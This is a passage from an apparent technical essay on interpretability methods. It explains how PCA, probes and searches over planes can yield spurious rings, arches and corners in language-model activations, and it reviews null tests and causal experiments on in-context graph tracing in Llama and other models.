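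Fresh prompts protect against noise but not against a coincidence in the model itself. If the mean activations for the seven days happen to fall in calendar order in some plane, they will do so again in the next thousand prompts. The earlier calculation predicts about 1.3 such planes, so a ring that replicates perfectly on new text may still be one of these coincidences.

To rule out this kind of coincidence, a researcher needs to test new items or a new structure. In graph tracing, she can place the words on the graph in a new random order, which isn't possible with the days of the week. If she has already settled on PC3 and PC4 at layer 21, and the prompt doesn't affect where the words fall on those components, each new order of seven words has a 1 in 360 chance of matching. The probability of two matches in a row is 1 in 129,600.

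This assumes that she draws from all 360 orders, but only 23 of them are compatible with the links in Park and colleagues' shuffled week. If a plane already shows one of the 23, an order drawn at random from those 23 matches it with probability 1/23, or about 4%.

### Random labels

A control task measures how much of a fit comes from the fitting method. Hewitt and Liang (2019) used one in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to test probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from activations. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same every time the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy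 on the control.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network can memorise nearly any labels. The control can also change which layer looks best. With a linear probe, the first layer of ELMo gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

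To apply this to a ring, the analyst fits the same regression to random positions for the same words. With seven class means, the regression fits the random positions as perfectly as the calendar positions, so the selectivity is zero. Shai and colleagues used a similar control for the fractal. They paired beliefs with the wrong inputs, but tested the fit on held-out inputs.

Control tasks can mislead too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control makes a word such as "love" either always a noun or always a verb, which is unlike real language and rewards memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the proposed method scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but an earlier test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Activations usually contain the identity of the word, so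 a method that reads them well can also recover labels that depend only on the word.

### Untrained networks

A search that finds the expected structure in a network with random weights can't be detecting something the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without a correction for multiple comparisons found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs.

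The researchers repeated the experiment with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. They fed it 300 film-review sentences and checked every principal component at every layer for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Several passed the usual 5% threshold, as about one in twenty should by chance. The researchers note that correcting for the number of tests should remove these.

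Effects are harder to judge when they are large compared with guessing but not compared with an untrained network. The researchers trained linear probes to recognise positive reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

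The analyst can run this baseline much like a permutation test, without any training. She randomises the network's weights, gives it the same prompts, runs the whole search and records the best score. She repeats this for many random initialisations, then calculates $p$ with the same formula.

She still has to decide which weights to randomise. In another experiment in the paper, linear regressions predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations at their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The trained embeddings alone, before any layers were applied, explained about 45% of the variance. After passing through layers with random weights, they still explained about 38% at the last layer. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones until the final layers, where the difference was clear. If the baseline had been guessing, the layers would have seemed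 to supply geography that was already in the embeddings. Weekday names also have trained embeddings, so randomising only the layers above them is the more informative baseline for finding out where a ring comes from.

A fully randomised network is a weak baseline, as the paper acknowledges. It lacks the trained network's very long vectors and large coordinates, so its leading components may reflect different kinds of variation. Scoring below the baseline doesn't prove that the information is missing, since much of the information about parts of speech is already in the embeddings and random layers preserve it.

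Methods that intervene on a network also need this baseline. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that changing the activations along it alters the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, recount earlier findings that the method found such directions even in untrained networks.

### Reporting every plane

The simplest remedy is for the analyst to list every layer, plane, window and scaling they looked at and say how many showed the shape. Readers can then compare that count with the number expected by chance, though neighbouring layers tend to match together. One clear ring among 480 weekday planes is about what a search would find by chance, but the same ring would be much better evidence if the analyst had chosen that plane and layer in advance.

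When the result is a score, the analyst can report it for both a layer fixed beforehand and the best layer. Rozner and Shain do this for a comparison method that separates two uses of the suffix "-er", as in "teacher" and "taller". On RoBERTa-large, another language model, the method scored 0.657 at the last layer and 0.893 at the best one, where 0.5 is chance. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between layers, because middle layers often separate meanings better than the last, but choosing the layer by its score also inflates that score.

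A full list of the hypotheses tested includes the ones that failed. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) reports on 141 hypotheses about networks trained on biological data, more than 70 of which had negative results. At least 15 had large positive effects that vanished under strict null models. One effect was positive in all 24 comparisons but did not survive the stricter check in any of the six groups of data.

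Listing the planes doesn't correct for the search, and the list is only as complete as the analyst's records. Analysts rarely report plots they glanced at and closed, or prompts they rewrote because the first ones "didn't work", so a chance rate calculated from the published list is usually too low.

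## Which shapes does the method itself produce?

Shuffling the labels shows how often a search succeeds by chance, but some shapes appear reliably without a search. When data change smoothly over time, position or layer, the leading components are waves, and plotting one wave against another gives an arch or a loop. PCA produces these shapes even when the data have no pattern beyond their smoothness. Shuffling the order of the data doesn't reveal this, because it also destroys the smoothness, so the real data fit the shape better than every shuffled version.

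### Why smooth data give waves

Suppose we have $n$ activations in order, for example one per time step, and the covariance between two of them depends only on how many steps apart they are. Statisticians call such a series stationary. Let $c(m)$ be the covariance between activations $m$ steps apart, and let $K$ be the $n \times n$ matrix with $c(i-j)$ in row $i$ and column $j$. The activations' scores on each principal component form an eigenvector of $K$, up to scale, so we can find the scores by finding the eigenvectors.

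Try a wave, $\cos(\theta j + \varphi)$. For a position $i$ far from both ends of the series,

$$\sum_j c(i-j)\cos(\theta j+\varphi) = \sum_m c(m)\cos(\theta i + \varphi - \theta m) = \Big[\sum_m c(m)\cos\theta m\Big]\cos(\theta i+\varphi).$$

The sine terms cancel because $c(m) = c(-m)$. Multiplying by $K$ therefore returns the same wave, scaled by the number in square brackets, which is its eigenvalue. If nearby activations are similar and distant ones are not, slow waves have the largest eigenvalues, because their neighbouring values have the same sign and add up. PC1 is then the slowest wave, PC2 the next slowest, and so on.

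The result is exact on a ring, which has no ends. The waves complete whole cycles and come in pairs, as in the idealised week. On a line, part of the sum is missing near each end, so the result is only approximate. Novembre and Stephens (2008), in the supplement to *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, describe the case where covariance decays exponentially with distance. The components are then close to cosines with half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and so on. On a square grid, they are close to products of a horizontal and a vertical cosine, the same patterns that JPEG compression uses. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a similar link between components and waves for lattices of any dimension.

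PCA can produce oscillating components even when nothing in the data oscillates, a point Shinn (2023) made about neuroscience in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. Dyer and Kording (2023) summarise the work in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, explaining that these components arise when signals are smooth in time or space, or when short signals start at slightly different times. They warn that very different data sets can therefore have nearly the same components, which makes it hard to interpret any one component.

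### A random walk that looks purposeful

In a random walk, each position is the previous position plus a random step, so the walk has no destination. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived what PCA produces when applied to a random walk. Their proof approximates the line of time steps as a ring. A shorter derivation uses the graph Laplacian from the discussion of Dirichlet energy.

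1. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, random steps are nearly perpendicular to each other. Treat them as exactly perpendicular, with length one.
2. Let $B$ be the matrix that subtracts each position from the next one. Then $BX_c = R$, where the rows of $R$ are the steps and $RR^\top = I$.
3. It follows that $X_cX_c^\top = (B^\top B)^{+}$, where the plus sign means that every non-zero eigenvalue is inverted.
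4. $B^\top B$ is the Laplacian of a graph that links each time step to the next. Its eigenvectors are $\cos(\pi k(t-\tfrac12)/n)$, with eigenvalues $2 - 2\cos(\pi k/n)$.

The patterns with the lowest energy thus have the highest variance, and the PCA plot of a random walk is the spectral embedding of a line. For a long walk, component $k$ explains $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, which is 61% for PC1, 15% for PC2 and 7% for PC3. The first two components together explain 76%, even though the walk has no preferred direction. A high share of variance in two components is therefore not evidence that a process is simple.

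Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched the formula very closely. The result holds for any distribution of steps with zero mean, as long as the steps spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* shows the effect appearing as dimensions are added. In five dimensions, the plot of the first two components looks random. With 250 points in 25 dimensions, it starts to look less random, and in 500 dimensions the walk goes steadily from left to right.

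### Arches, loops and almost a week

Two cosines plotted against each other trace a Lissajous curve. With each axis scaled to run from −1 to 1, the random walk's curves have simple equations.

| Horizontal and vertical axes | Equation | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 and PC2 | $y = 2x^2 - 1$ | An arch (a parabola) |
| PC1 and PC3 | $y = 4x^3 - 3x$ | An S lying on its side |
| PC2 and PC3 | $y^2 = \tfrac12(x+1)(2x-1)^2$ | A loop with two loose ends |

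In the plot of PC2 and PC3, the middle two thirds of the walk forms a closed loop, and the first and last sixths form two loose ends. An analyst looking for a ring could easily mistake this shape for one, especially with few points.

Suppose a model represents the days of the week as a path from Monday to Sunday, with steps that are equal in length and perpendicular to one another. The formula gives PC1 63% of the variance among the seven means, PC2 17% and PC3 8%. The days go round the centre of the PC2–PC3 plot in the order Monday, Sunday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, Friday, Saturday. This is the calendar ring with Monday and Sunday swapped, and a lenient analyst could accept it as evidence of a ring even though the model has no link from Sunday back to Monday. An analyst who dismissed PC1 as nuisance variation would be most at risk of this mistake.

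The variances help to tell a ring from a line. A regular ring has equal variance in its first two components, while a line has about four times as much variance in PC1 as in PC2. A line doesn't explain the rings that Engels and colleagues found in PC2 and PC3, because PC1 there tracks how strongly the features respond, and the days are in exact calendar order.

Greenish warbler populations form a ring around the Tibetan plateau on a map, but genetically they form a line, because the western and eastern populations overlap in Siberia without interbreeding there. When Novembre and Stephens ran PCA on the birds' genetic markers, they got a horseshoe, and in this case its opening matched the genetic gap. PC1 followed position along the habitat, and PC2 followed distance from its middle.

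### Network training and the layers of a transformer

Researchers using PCA to plot how a network's weights change during training had noticed that most of the variance lies in the first two components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared such plots with random walks. They trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, for 150,000 steps. Because PCA on that many weights was infeasible, they randomly projected the weights onto 30,000 dimensions, then analysed 1,500 steps each from the start, middle and end of training.

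The curves from the middle of training strongly resemble those of a random walk, but they have more variance along PC1 and the ends of the arch turn outwards. This suggests that the weights move in a consistent direction over long spans. The information about training is in these differences from a random walk, not in the arch itself.

Their second model, a linear classifier trained on small photographs, behaved more like a random walk with a pull towards a fixed point. If the pull removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance to that point at each step, the influence of an earlier position lasts roughly $1/\alpha$ steps. In simulations of 1,000 steps, the curves were nearly identical to an ordinary random walk's at $\alpha = 0.0001$ and unrecognisable at $\alpha = 0.1$. The artefact therefore requires data that are smooth over a large part of the plotted range, not just between immediate neighbours.

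Activations across layers often meet this condition, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If the outputs of different layers were unrelated, the stream would be a random walk over depth. With the embedding and 32 layers, the first three components would again explain 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. PC1 would rise steadily from the first layer to the last, and PC2 would rise to a peak in the middle and then fall.

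"The purposeful drunkard" describes people interpreting curves like these as two behaviours of a network, one that develops with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers and then fades. Its author was also misled by a similar plot, from a sampler that explores the weights around a trained solution by adding noise. All the large-scale measurements suggested that the sampler was stable, but the plot seemed to show it moving in a particular direction, so the author and a colleague concluded that it must have a hidden directional bias.

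One reader of the post suggests a test much like parallel analysis, but that test would also find structure in a random walk, because a random walk's positions are highly correlated. A more useful null model keeps the walk and removes only its direction. For layers, the analyst could randomly flip the sign of each layer's average update, which preserves its length, then add the updates up again from the same embedding and refit the components. If the real plot looks like these surrogates, it is no evidence that the layers work together. If PC1 explains much more of the variance in the real data than in the surrogates, the updates tend to point the same way.

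### Waves on genetic maps

Population geneticists argued for a long time about the same artefact. From the late 1970s, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues ran PCA on gene frequencies from human populations and drew each component as a map. The maps showed gradients and waves across continents, which the researchers interpreted as traces of particular ancient migrations. Novembre and Stephens found that the patterns resemble the waves PCA produces for any spatial data in which nearby populations are more alike than distant ones.

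Ten simulations modelled populations on a square habitat where neighbours exchanged migrants at a constant rate everywhere, with no expansion or mass movement. PC1 was always a gradient across the habitat, and PC2 was always a gradient at right angles to it. PC3 was usually shaped like a saddle and PC4 like a mound. The direction of the first gradient varied from run to run, yet about 10 of the 45 pairs of runs had roughly matching maps for both PC1 and PC2. Even a match between two independent data sets is therefore weak evidence of a shared history.

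A component can pass a significance test without having a separate cause. In a simulation of 50 individuals spread along a line, 12 components passed a standard test, although the individuals differed systematically only in where they lived. The extra components exceeded the noise, but they were further waves along the same line. An analyst who gave each component its own historical cause would have proposed up to 11 causes that didn't exist.

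The migrations may still have happened. Migration can also create gradients, so the maps are compatible with it, but they can't distinguish it from other causes. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) later combined PCA with a model of how similarity falls with distance, so that analysts can look for population structure after accounting for the waves.

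The grid in graph tracing is another example, since its two slowest-varying patterns are gradients of this kind. If similarity between words falls with distance on the graph for any reason, PC1 and PC2 will tend to show a grid. The plot is good evidence that the prompt made nearby words similar, but the grid shape adds little evidence about how the model did it.

### Rotations in motor cortex

Neuroscientists had to work out what a plot proves when the method chooses the plane to show the expected shape. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland and colleagues (2012) recorded neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for targets. In certain planes, the population's activity rotated in a similar way across many different reaches. They took this as evidence that motor cortex works as a dynamical system, in which current activity drives later activity, rather than simply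 representing movement features such as direction or speed.

They found the planes with a method called jPCA. It first reduces the data to a few principal components, then fits the rule $\dot{x} = Mx$, which predicts the rate of change of the activity $x$ from its current value. It requires that $M^\top = -M$, so the fit can only produce rotations, and it keeps the plane where the fitted rotation is fastest. jPCA will therefore return a plane of rotation for nearly any data, so a plane is evidence of rotation only if the rotation fits the data well.

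Critics argued that ordinary responses could fit quite well. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* contains an example that shows why. Suppose every neuron produces the same single bump of activity, $z(t)$, with its own strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. Then

$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t).$$

The population now has two dimensions, one following the bump and one following its slope. A plot of the slope against the bump traces a loop that starts and ends near the origin, which looks like a rotation. If the shifts average zero and are unrelated to the strengths, the two directions are perpendicular and PCA separates them.

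To see what jPCA would do, let $s$ be the standard deviation of the shifts and leave out the centring. The scores are $z$ and $s z'$, and the best-fitting speed of rotation is

$$\omega = \frac{2s\int z'^2\,dt}{\int z^2\,dt + s^2\int z'^2\,dt}.$$

This is positive for every bump. For a bell-shaped bump with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, and shifts of 50 milliseconds, the fit gives about 0.7 turns per second. No neuron in this example influences any other, and each fires once. Dyer and Kording credit Lebedev and colleagues (2019) with showing that jPCA can find rotational dynamics that don't exist.

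### What survived the surrogate test

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, proposed a test for claims of this kind. *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, an editorial about their method, describes the aim as a suitable null distribution for population activity, and mentions the motor-cortex rotations as one of the most prominent results in question. The test works like this:

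1. Measure the correlations in the recordings across times, across neurons and across conditions (here, the different reaches).
2. Generate random data that keep all three sets of correlations but are otherwise unstructured. These surrogates are as smooth as the recordings.
3. Run the complete jPCA analysis on each surrogate and record how well a rotation fits.
4. Compare the fit for the real recordings with the fits for the surrogates.

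The rotations in motor cortex were stronger than in the surrogates, so smoothness and these simpler correlations do not account for them. This is a much better argument than the original plot alone, but it doesn't settle what causes the rotations. The three sets of correlations do not include the order in which neurons tend to peak, so a population with fixed delays, like the one in the example, could also show stronger rotations than the surrogates without being a dynamical system.

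*Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* provides further evidence without choosing a plane. It treats recordings as a three-way table of neurons, conditions and times, and finds the side along which the table is simplest, meaning that a few basic patterns reproduce most of it. In idealised linear models, responses that reflect outside variables are simplest across neurons, while responses that reflect the population's own dynamics are simplest across conditions. All the data sets from visual cortex were simplest across neurons, and all those from motor cortex were simplest across conditions. Among existing models of motor cortex, only the dynamical ones matched the recordings.

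The support for the dynamical account therefore comes from the surrogates and the tensor comparison, not from jPCA finding a rotation. The same test would suit a claim that activations rotate over the course of a text. The surrogates would keep the correlations across token positions, prompts and coordinates, and each would go through the same search for a plane as the real activations.

### Corners for random categories

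Unordered classes also have a default shape. Some researchers have argued that language models represent a category as a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron, with one corner for each member. The corners for animals might be mammals, birds, reptiles and fish. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports similar polytopes for random concepts and disputes what such shapes show.

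In high-dimensional space, unrelated classes can be expected to form perfectly separate corners. Two independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so they are almost perpendicular. If four such vectors have equal length, the distances between them differ by only about 1%, so they form a nearly perfect tetrahedron. More vectors form the equivalent shape in more dimensions.

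Averaging doesn't remove the effect. If an analyst assigns unrelated words to four groups of 50 and averages each group, the means are only about a seventh as long as the individual vectors, but they still form a tetrahedron. The size of the shape is more informative than the shape itself, because the means of related words should shrink less. Unequal distances are also informative. If birds were reliably closer to reptiles than to fish, that would be a relation random groups lack.

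### When a wave reflects a real variable

A wave in PC1 often reflects real structure. If similarity falls smoothly with distance along a line, PC1 puts the items in their true order, as it did with the warblers. But it is a mistake to infer more from the later components, for example by treating PC2 as a separate process, its peak as an event, or a loop as a repeating cycle.

Refitting the components to a different range of layers is a simple way to check whether a peak in PC2 is an artefact. An artefact peaks near the middle of the range, so it should move from about layer 16 to about layer 20 when the range changes from layers 0 to 32 to layers 8 to 32. A peak caused by something the network does at layer 16 should stay there.

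The check is less clear when some steps are longer than others. In a random walk whose steps slowly grow, PC2 turns roughly where the walk has covered half its total path length, which is later than the middle step. The turning point can then carry information about the process even though the method produces the arch. A commenter on the purposeful drunkard post claims that when a network develops in stages, PC1 tends to track how far it has developed, and PC2 tends to turn near the midpoint of development, which can differ from the midpoint in training time. The commenter had only a partial proof and advised readers to treat the idea with caution.

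For a ring, the corresponding question is whether the two ends meet in the data. Suppose two months appear together in text at a rate that depends only on how far apart they are in the year, with December as close to January as June is to July. If a model's activations reproduced those similarities, its months would form a ring, by the same calculation as for the idealised week. PCA would give this wave pattern for any such data, but the ring would also accurately show a cycle in the text. If December and January were no more alike than December and June, the months would form an arch instead.

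Items left out of the fit provide a stronger test. Engels and colleagues used phrases for early and late on Monday. The positions of those phrases are better evidence of a continuous variable than the ring itself, because seven separate clusters could form a ring with nothing meaningful between them.

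## Does the model use the structure that the plot shows?

A grid in a plot of PC1 and PC2 shows how the activations are arranged, but not whether later layers use that arrangement. To find out, researchers change activations or switch off parts of the network while the model runs, and check whether its output changes. Several groups have done this for in-context graph tracing and reached different conclusions.

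Park and colleagues first argue from timing. The energy of the activations reaches its minimum shortly before accuracy starts to rise steeply, and they conclude that the reorganisation of the activations lets the model do the task well. But timing can't establish this, since one process could produce the geometry early and the accuracy later, so they also tried moving a word within the grid.

### Moving a word to another node

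Suppose the walk has just reached word $i$. Park and colleagues pick a target word $j$ and compute its mean activation $\bar h_j$ over the last 200 tokens. They then give the current activation $h$ the target's scores on the first two components and leave everything else alone:

$$h' = h + \sum_{k=1}^{2} \left(v_k\cdot \bar h_j - v_k\cdot h\right)v_k.$$

If the model reads its position on the graph from these two components, it should now predict a neighbour of $j$. The researchers ran this test on 1,000 prompts and tried every other node as the target $j$. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the target.

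| Intervention | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |
| First two components | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| First three components | 77% | 68% | 42% |

The first row isn't zero because a neighbour of the original word is sometimes also a neighbour of the target.

The hexagonal results contain an error. With two components moved, the paper reports that a valid neighbour is among the top three predictions 32% of the time and that valid neighbours get 69% of the probability on average, which can't both be right. A node in this lattice has at most three neighbours, so if none of them is in the top three, three other words are at least as probable and the neighbours get at most half the probability. The average could then be at most 32% plus half of 68%, which is 66%. The results for three components are inconsistent in the same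 way. Most likely the columns are out of order in these two rows. If so, the top prediction was valid 32% and 46% of the time, close to the printed values.

Two components out of thousands therefore have a large effect on the prediction, but they don't account for all of it. Two components are enough to draw a ring, so if the model used only the position on the ring, a third should add little. Instead, it adds 16 percentage points. Park and colleagues call their method rudimentary and the causal relationship strong but incomplete.

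The experiment also doesn't show what information the model uses from the two components. Ten words on a ring occupy ten different points, so the scores identify the word as well as its position. Suppose the model doesn't use the ring and only looks up which words followed the current word earlier in the prompt. Giving it the scores of "apple" could make it look up "apple" and then predict that word's neighbours on the graph. The random vector doesn't rule this out, because it carries no information about the target. A better control would copy the target's scores on two components that don't show the ring. Another would move the activation to points between words, as Engels and colleagues did with the weekdays.

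### Induction circuits

Arditi (2026), who wrote the ICLR Blogposts replication of the grid experiment, argues that the model does use such a lookup. The proposed mechanism is an induction circuit, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). It consists of two types of attention head, the units that carry information between positions in a transformer:

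1. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. In "apple bird", the activation at "bird" now also records that "apple" came before it.
2. When "apple" appears again, an induction head looks for positions whose preceding token was "apple". It finds "bird" and raises the probability that "bird" comes next.

In a random walk, consecutive words are always neighbours on the grid, so every word the circuit retrieves is a valid next step. Once the text contains "apple" followed by each of its neighbours, the circuit can spread the probability over all of them without representing the grid as a whole.

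To test this, Arditi gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of 32 random tokens, each repeated once, and scored all 1,024 attention heads on how closely they followed each of the two patterns. Arditi then set the output of the highest-scoring heads to zero during graph tracing.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in PC1 and PC2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random others | about 0.85 | Not shown |
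| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | Not shown |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Still there |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | Not shown |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

Without the top induction heads, accuracy is lower but still improves as the context grows. Without the top previous-token heads, it stops improving. This fits the circuit, because induction heads can't find the right positions unless previous-token heads have marked them.

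In the fourth row, the grid remains but accuracy falls by more than half, so having the grid is not enough to do the task. These results don't show whether the grid is necessary, because switching off the previous-token heads damages both the grid and the lookup.

The abstract of the ICLR Blogposts article says that induction circuits can fully explain the model's performance. The ablations support a weaker claim, because accuracy with the top 32 induction heads turned off is still about twice the 0.2 that guessing at random would give. Lower-ranked induction heads or some other mechanism may account for the remaining accuracy.

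Park and colleagues rejected copying because neither of their two copying rules matched the model's accuracy curve. But both rules assume perfect copying, which reaches full accuracy after the current word has appeared only once or twice. On the hexagonal lattice, Llama did worse than both rules. An induction circuit that needs many repetitions before it copies reliably would also do worse, so the mismatch is evidence against perfect copying but not against induction circuits.

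### How copying the previous word can draw the graph

Arditi also proposes an explanation of the grid itself. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each activation, and in a random walk that word is a neighbour. Over many occurrences a word follows each of its neighbours about equally often. Its class mean is therefore roughly its own vector plus the average of its neighbours' vectors:

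$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{d_i}\sum_{j \text{ next to } i} e_j,$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours. One application of this rule was enough to draw a grid from random vectors.

On a ring of ten words, the rule does the same thing as one round of the averaging described earlier, except that the resulting vectors are twice as long. It multiplies a wave with $k$ cycles by $1+\cos(2\pi k/10)$, so the wave's variance becomes proportional to $(1+\cos(2\pi k/10))^2$. As before, the plane that shows the ring holds about 60% of the variance after one round.

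That calculation assumes a random walk, but for the ring Park and colleagues used a list of randomly drawn pairs of neighbours. The second word of each pair follows its neighbour, but the first follows the last word of an unrelated pair. So only about half the occurrences of a word are mixed with a neighbour. The other half are mixed with random words, whose average is the same for every word, so PCA removes it when centring the data. The multiplier becomes $1+\tfrac12\cos(2\pi k/10)$, and the ring's share is smaller but still the largest (see the "Random pairs" column of the table).

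| Cycles round the ring | No mixing | Random walk | Random pairs | Random walk, copies in separate directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the ring) | 22% | 60% | 44% | 25% |
| 2 | 22% | 31% | 30% | 17% |
| 3 | 22% | 9% | 16% | 17% |
| 4 | 22% | 1% | 8% | 25% |
| 5 (alternating signs) | 11% | 0% | 3% | 15% |

The last column concerns a limitation that Arditi points out. The rule adds the neighbour's vector unchanged, whereas a real attention head first multiplies it by a matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B that matrix has rank at most 128, so one head can't copy a vector of 4,096 numbers exactly.

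Suppose the heads write their copies in directions perpendicular to all the original word vectors. Two words then become similar only if they share a neighbour, which on the ring means they are two steps apart. The variances become proportional to $1+\cos^2(2\pi k/10)$. The alternating pattern is now PC1, with 15% of the variance, while the ring's two components have about 13% each and tie with the two four-cycle components. A plot of the first two components would no longer reliably show a ring. The explanation therefore depends on the heads keeping enough of the copied vector's original direction.

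Arditi has some evidence that activations contain a copy of the previous word. When the last 200 activations are plotted separately instead of as class means, those for the same word split into clusters according to the word before it. Activations at "math" after "plane" lie between the centres for "plane" and "math", as expected if the copy points in roughly the same direction as the original. This is hard to explain if the activation records only a position on a finished map, because then the previous word shouldn't matter.

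Previous-token heads alone also can't explain why the grid becomes clear only after hundreds of tokens, since they work from the start of the text. Park and colleagues always average over the last 50 tokens, so their means at 1,400 tokens include no more occurrences than those at 200, and better averaging can't explain the delay in their plots. Something else must build up as the context grows. Arditi suggests that the theory of Yang and colleagues, in which attention mixes vectors repeatedly over both context and layers, may give a fuller account.

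The ablations also cover only the 4-by-4 grid task, which a model can solve by copying. According to *Belief or Circuitry?*, Ransome replicated Arditi's findings and extended them to other graphs. Arditi mentions work by Yona and colleagues (2025) in which examples in a prompt overrode a word's usual meaning, so activations that change with context may well matter in other tasks.

### Using the grid for something else

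A model that had learned a map of the words could use it for more than predicting the next step. Lepori and colleagues tested this with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13b. They call a representation in the activations deployable in a given context if it causally affects the response, and inert if it does not.

In their first experiment, the model had to name a valid next word for a walk that was either in the user's message, with several formatting tokens between it and the answer, or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model continued. The models did well when they continued the walk but struggled when they had to answer after the formatting tokens. Yet the activations during the walk reflected the graph about equally well in both cases, and slightly better when the walk was in the user's message. A context of 1,500 tokens didn't help.

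Induction circuits would produce the same pattern. When the walk ends at "apple", the induction heads can immediately search for earlier uses of "apple". After a formatting token, the model first has to identify which word to search for.

The second experiment was harder. After the walk, the model saw examples of a rule such as "move two rows down", written only as pairs of words, and had to apply the rule to a new word. All the models did poorly, with their best results, around 40%, coming from moving one or two rows down on the 4-by-4 grid.

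Simple guessing might explain much of that. For the one-row rule, Lepori and colleagues calculate that picking any word seen next to the given one would be right 33% of the time. The two-row rule has a shortcut that they don't discuss. On a 4-by-4 grid, this rule pairs each of the eight words in the top half with one in the bottom half, so every word belongs to exactly one pair. The prompt shows six pairs, which leaves four unused words. One of these is the word in the question, so guessing among the other three is also right 33% of the time. Nothing shows that the models guessed this way, but 40% is weak evidence that they used the grid.

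Lepori and colleagues also checked whether the rule was too difficult. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models scored above 75% on the 4-by-4 grid. The words in the examples also reflected the graph less well than the same words during the walk. Adding three complete examples of the task to the prompt didn't solve the problem.

They also tried the second experiment on four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of these did much better when the words were arranged in a line, but all did poorly on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid explicitly. The researchers couldn't see these models' activations, so they couldn't check whether the activations contained a grid. Newer models may do better.

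These experiments show that a model can form the grid without being able to apply it to a new task. They are weaker evidence about whether the model uses the grid in the original task, because it could use the grid to choose the next step there and still fail to use it for anything else. Lepori and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so the description of the grid as "inert" is inferred from failure on the later tasks.

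### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that the model infers the overall structure as well as copying from the prompt. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that alternated every 100 tokens between a walk on a 4-by-4 grid and a walk on a ring of sixteen words, and varied the proportion of each.

Their behavioural evidence comes from curves fitted to the model's accuracy, which show that it needed more context to commit to the grid than to the ring. They interpret this as a preference for simpler structures, since listing the grid's 24 links takes 96 bits and listing the ring's 16 takes 64. They argue that induction heads would show no such preference. But the grid also has more transitions to learn, with 48 ordered pairs of neighbours compared with the ring's 32, so each pair appears less often in a walk of the same length. A circuit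 that copies a pair only after it has appeared several times would also be slower on the grid, so the curves can't separate the two explanations.

Another part of the case comes from PCA. In one version of the experiment, both graphs used the same sixteen words. Kowalyshyn and colleagues report that when there was an equal amount of text from each graph, both graphs appeared in the activations at once, in orthogonal subspaces. They say a circuit that collects local transitions would instead produce a single blend of the two.

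Principal components are orthogonal by construction, so their orthogonality is not evidence about the model. If one pair of components shows a grid and another pair shows a ring, their planes are at right angles however the model represents the two structures.

A blend could also contain both graphs. If the grid and ring arrangements are unrelated, and the neighbour-mixing rule takes half of each word's neighbours from each graph, then applying the rule to random vectors gives the slowest patterns of both graphs roughly twice the variance of an average pattern. Local copying alone would make both graphs stand out, so PCA could recover them from the same blended vectors.

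The energy measurements also don't support the paper's conclusion that the internal geometry and the rise in accuracy move together. The paper reports that the ring becomes clearer in the plot between 200 and 1,400 tokens, while the normalised energy goes from 0.785 at short context to 0.828 ± 0.076 at 1,400. Lower energy means that neighbours are closer together, so the change is in the wrong direction, though it is smaller than the stated uncertainty. Unrelated points on a ring of sixteen would score about 1.07 and the lowest possible score is about 0.08, so both values are much nearer to unrelated points than to a clean ring. A ring can still become clearer in the first two components while the energy over all dimensions rises.

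### Patching and steering between graphs

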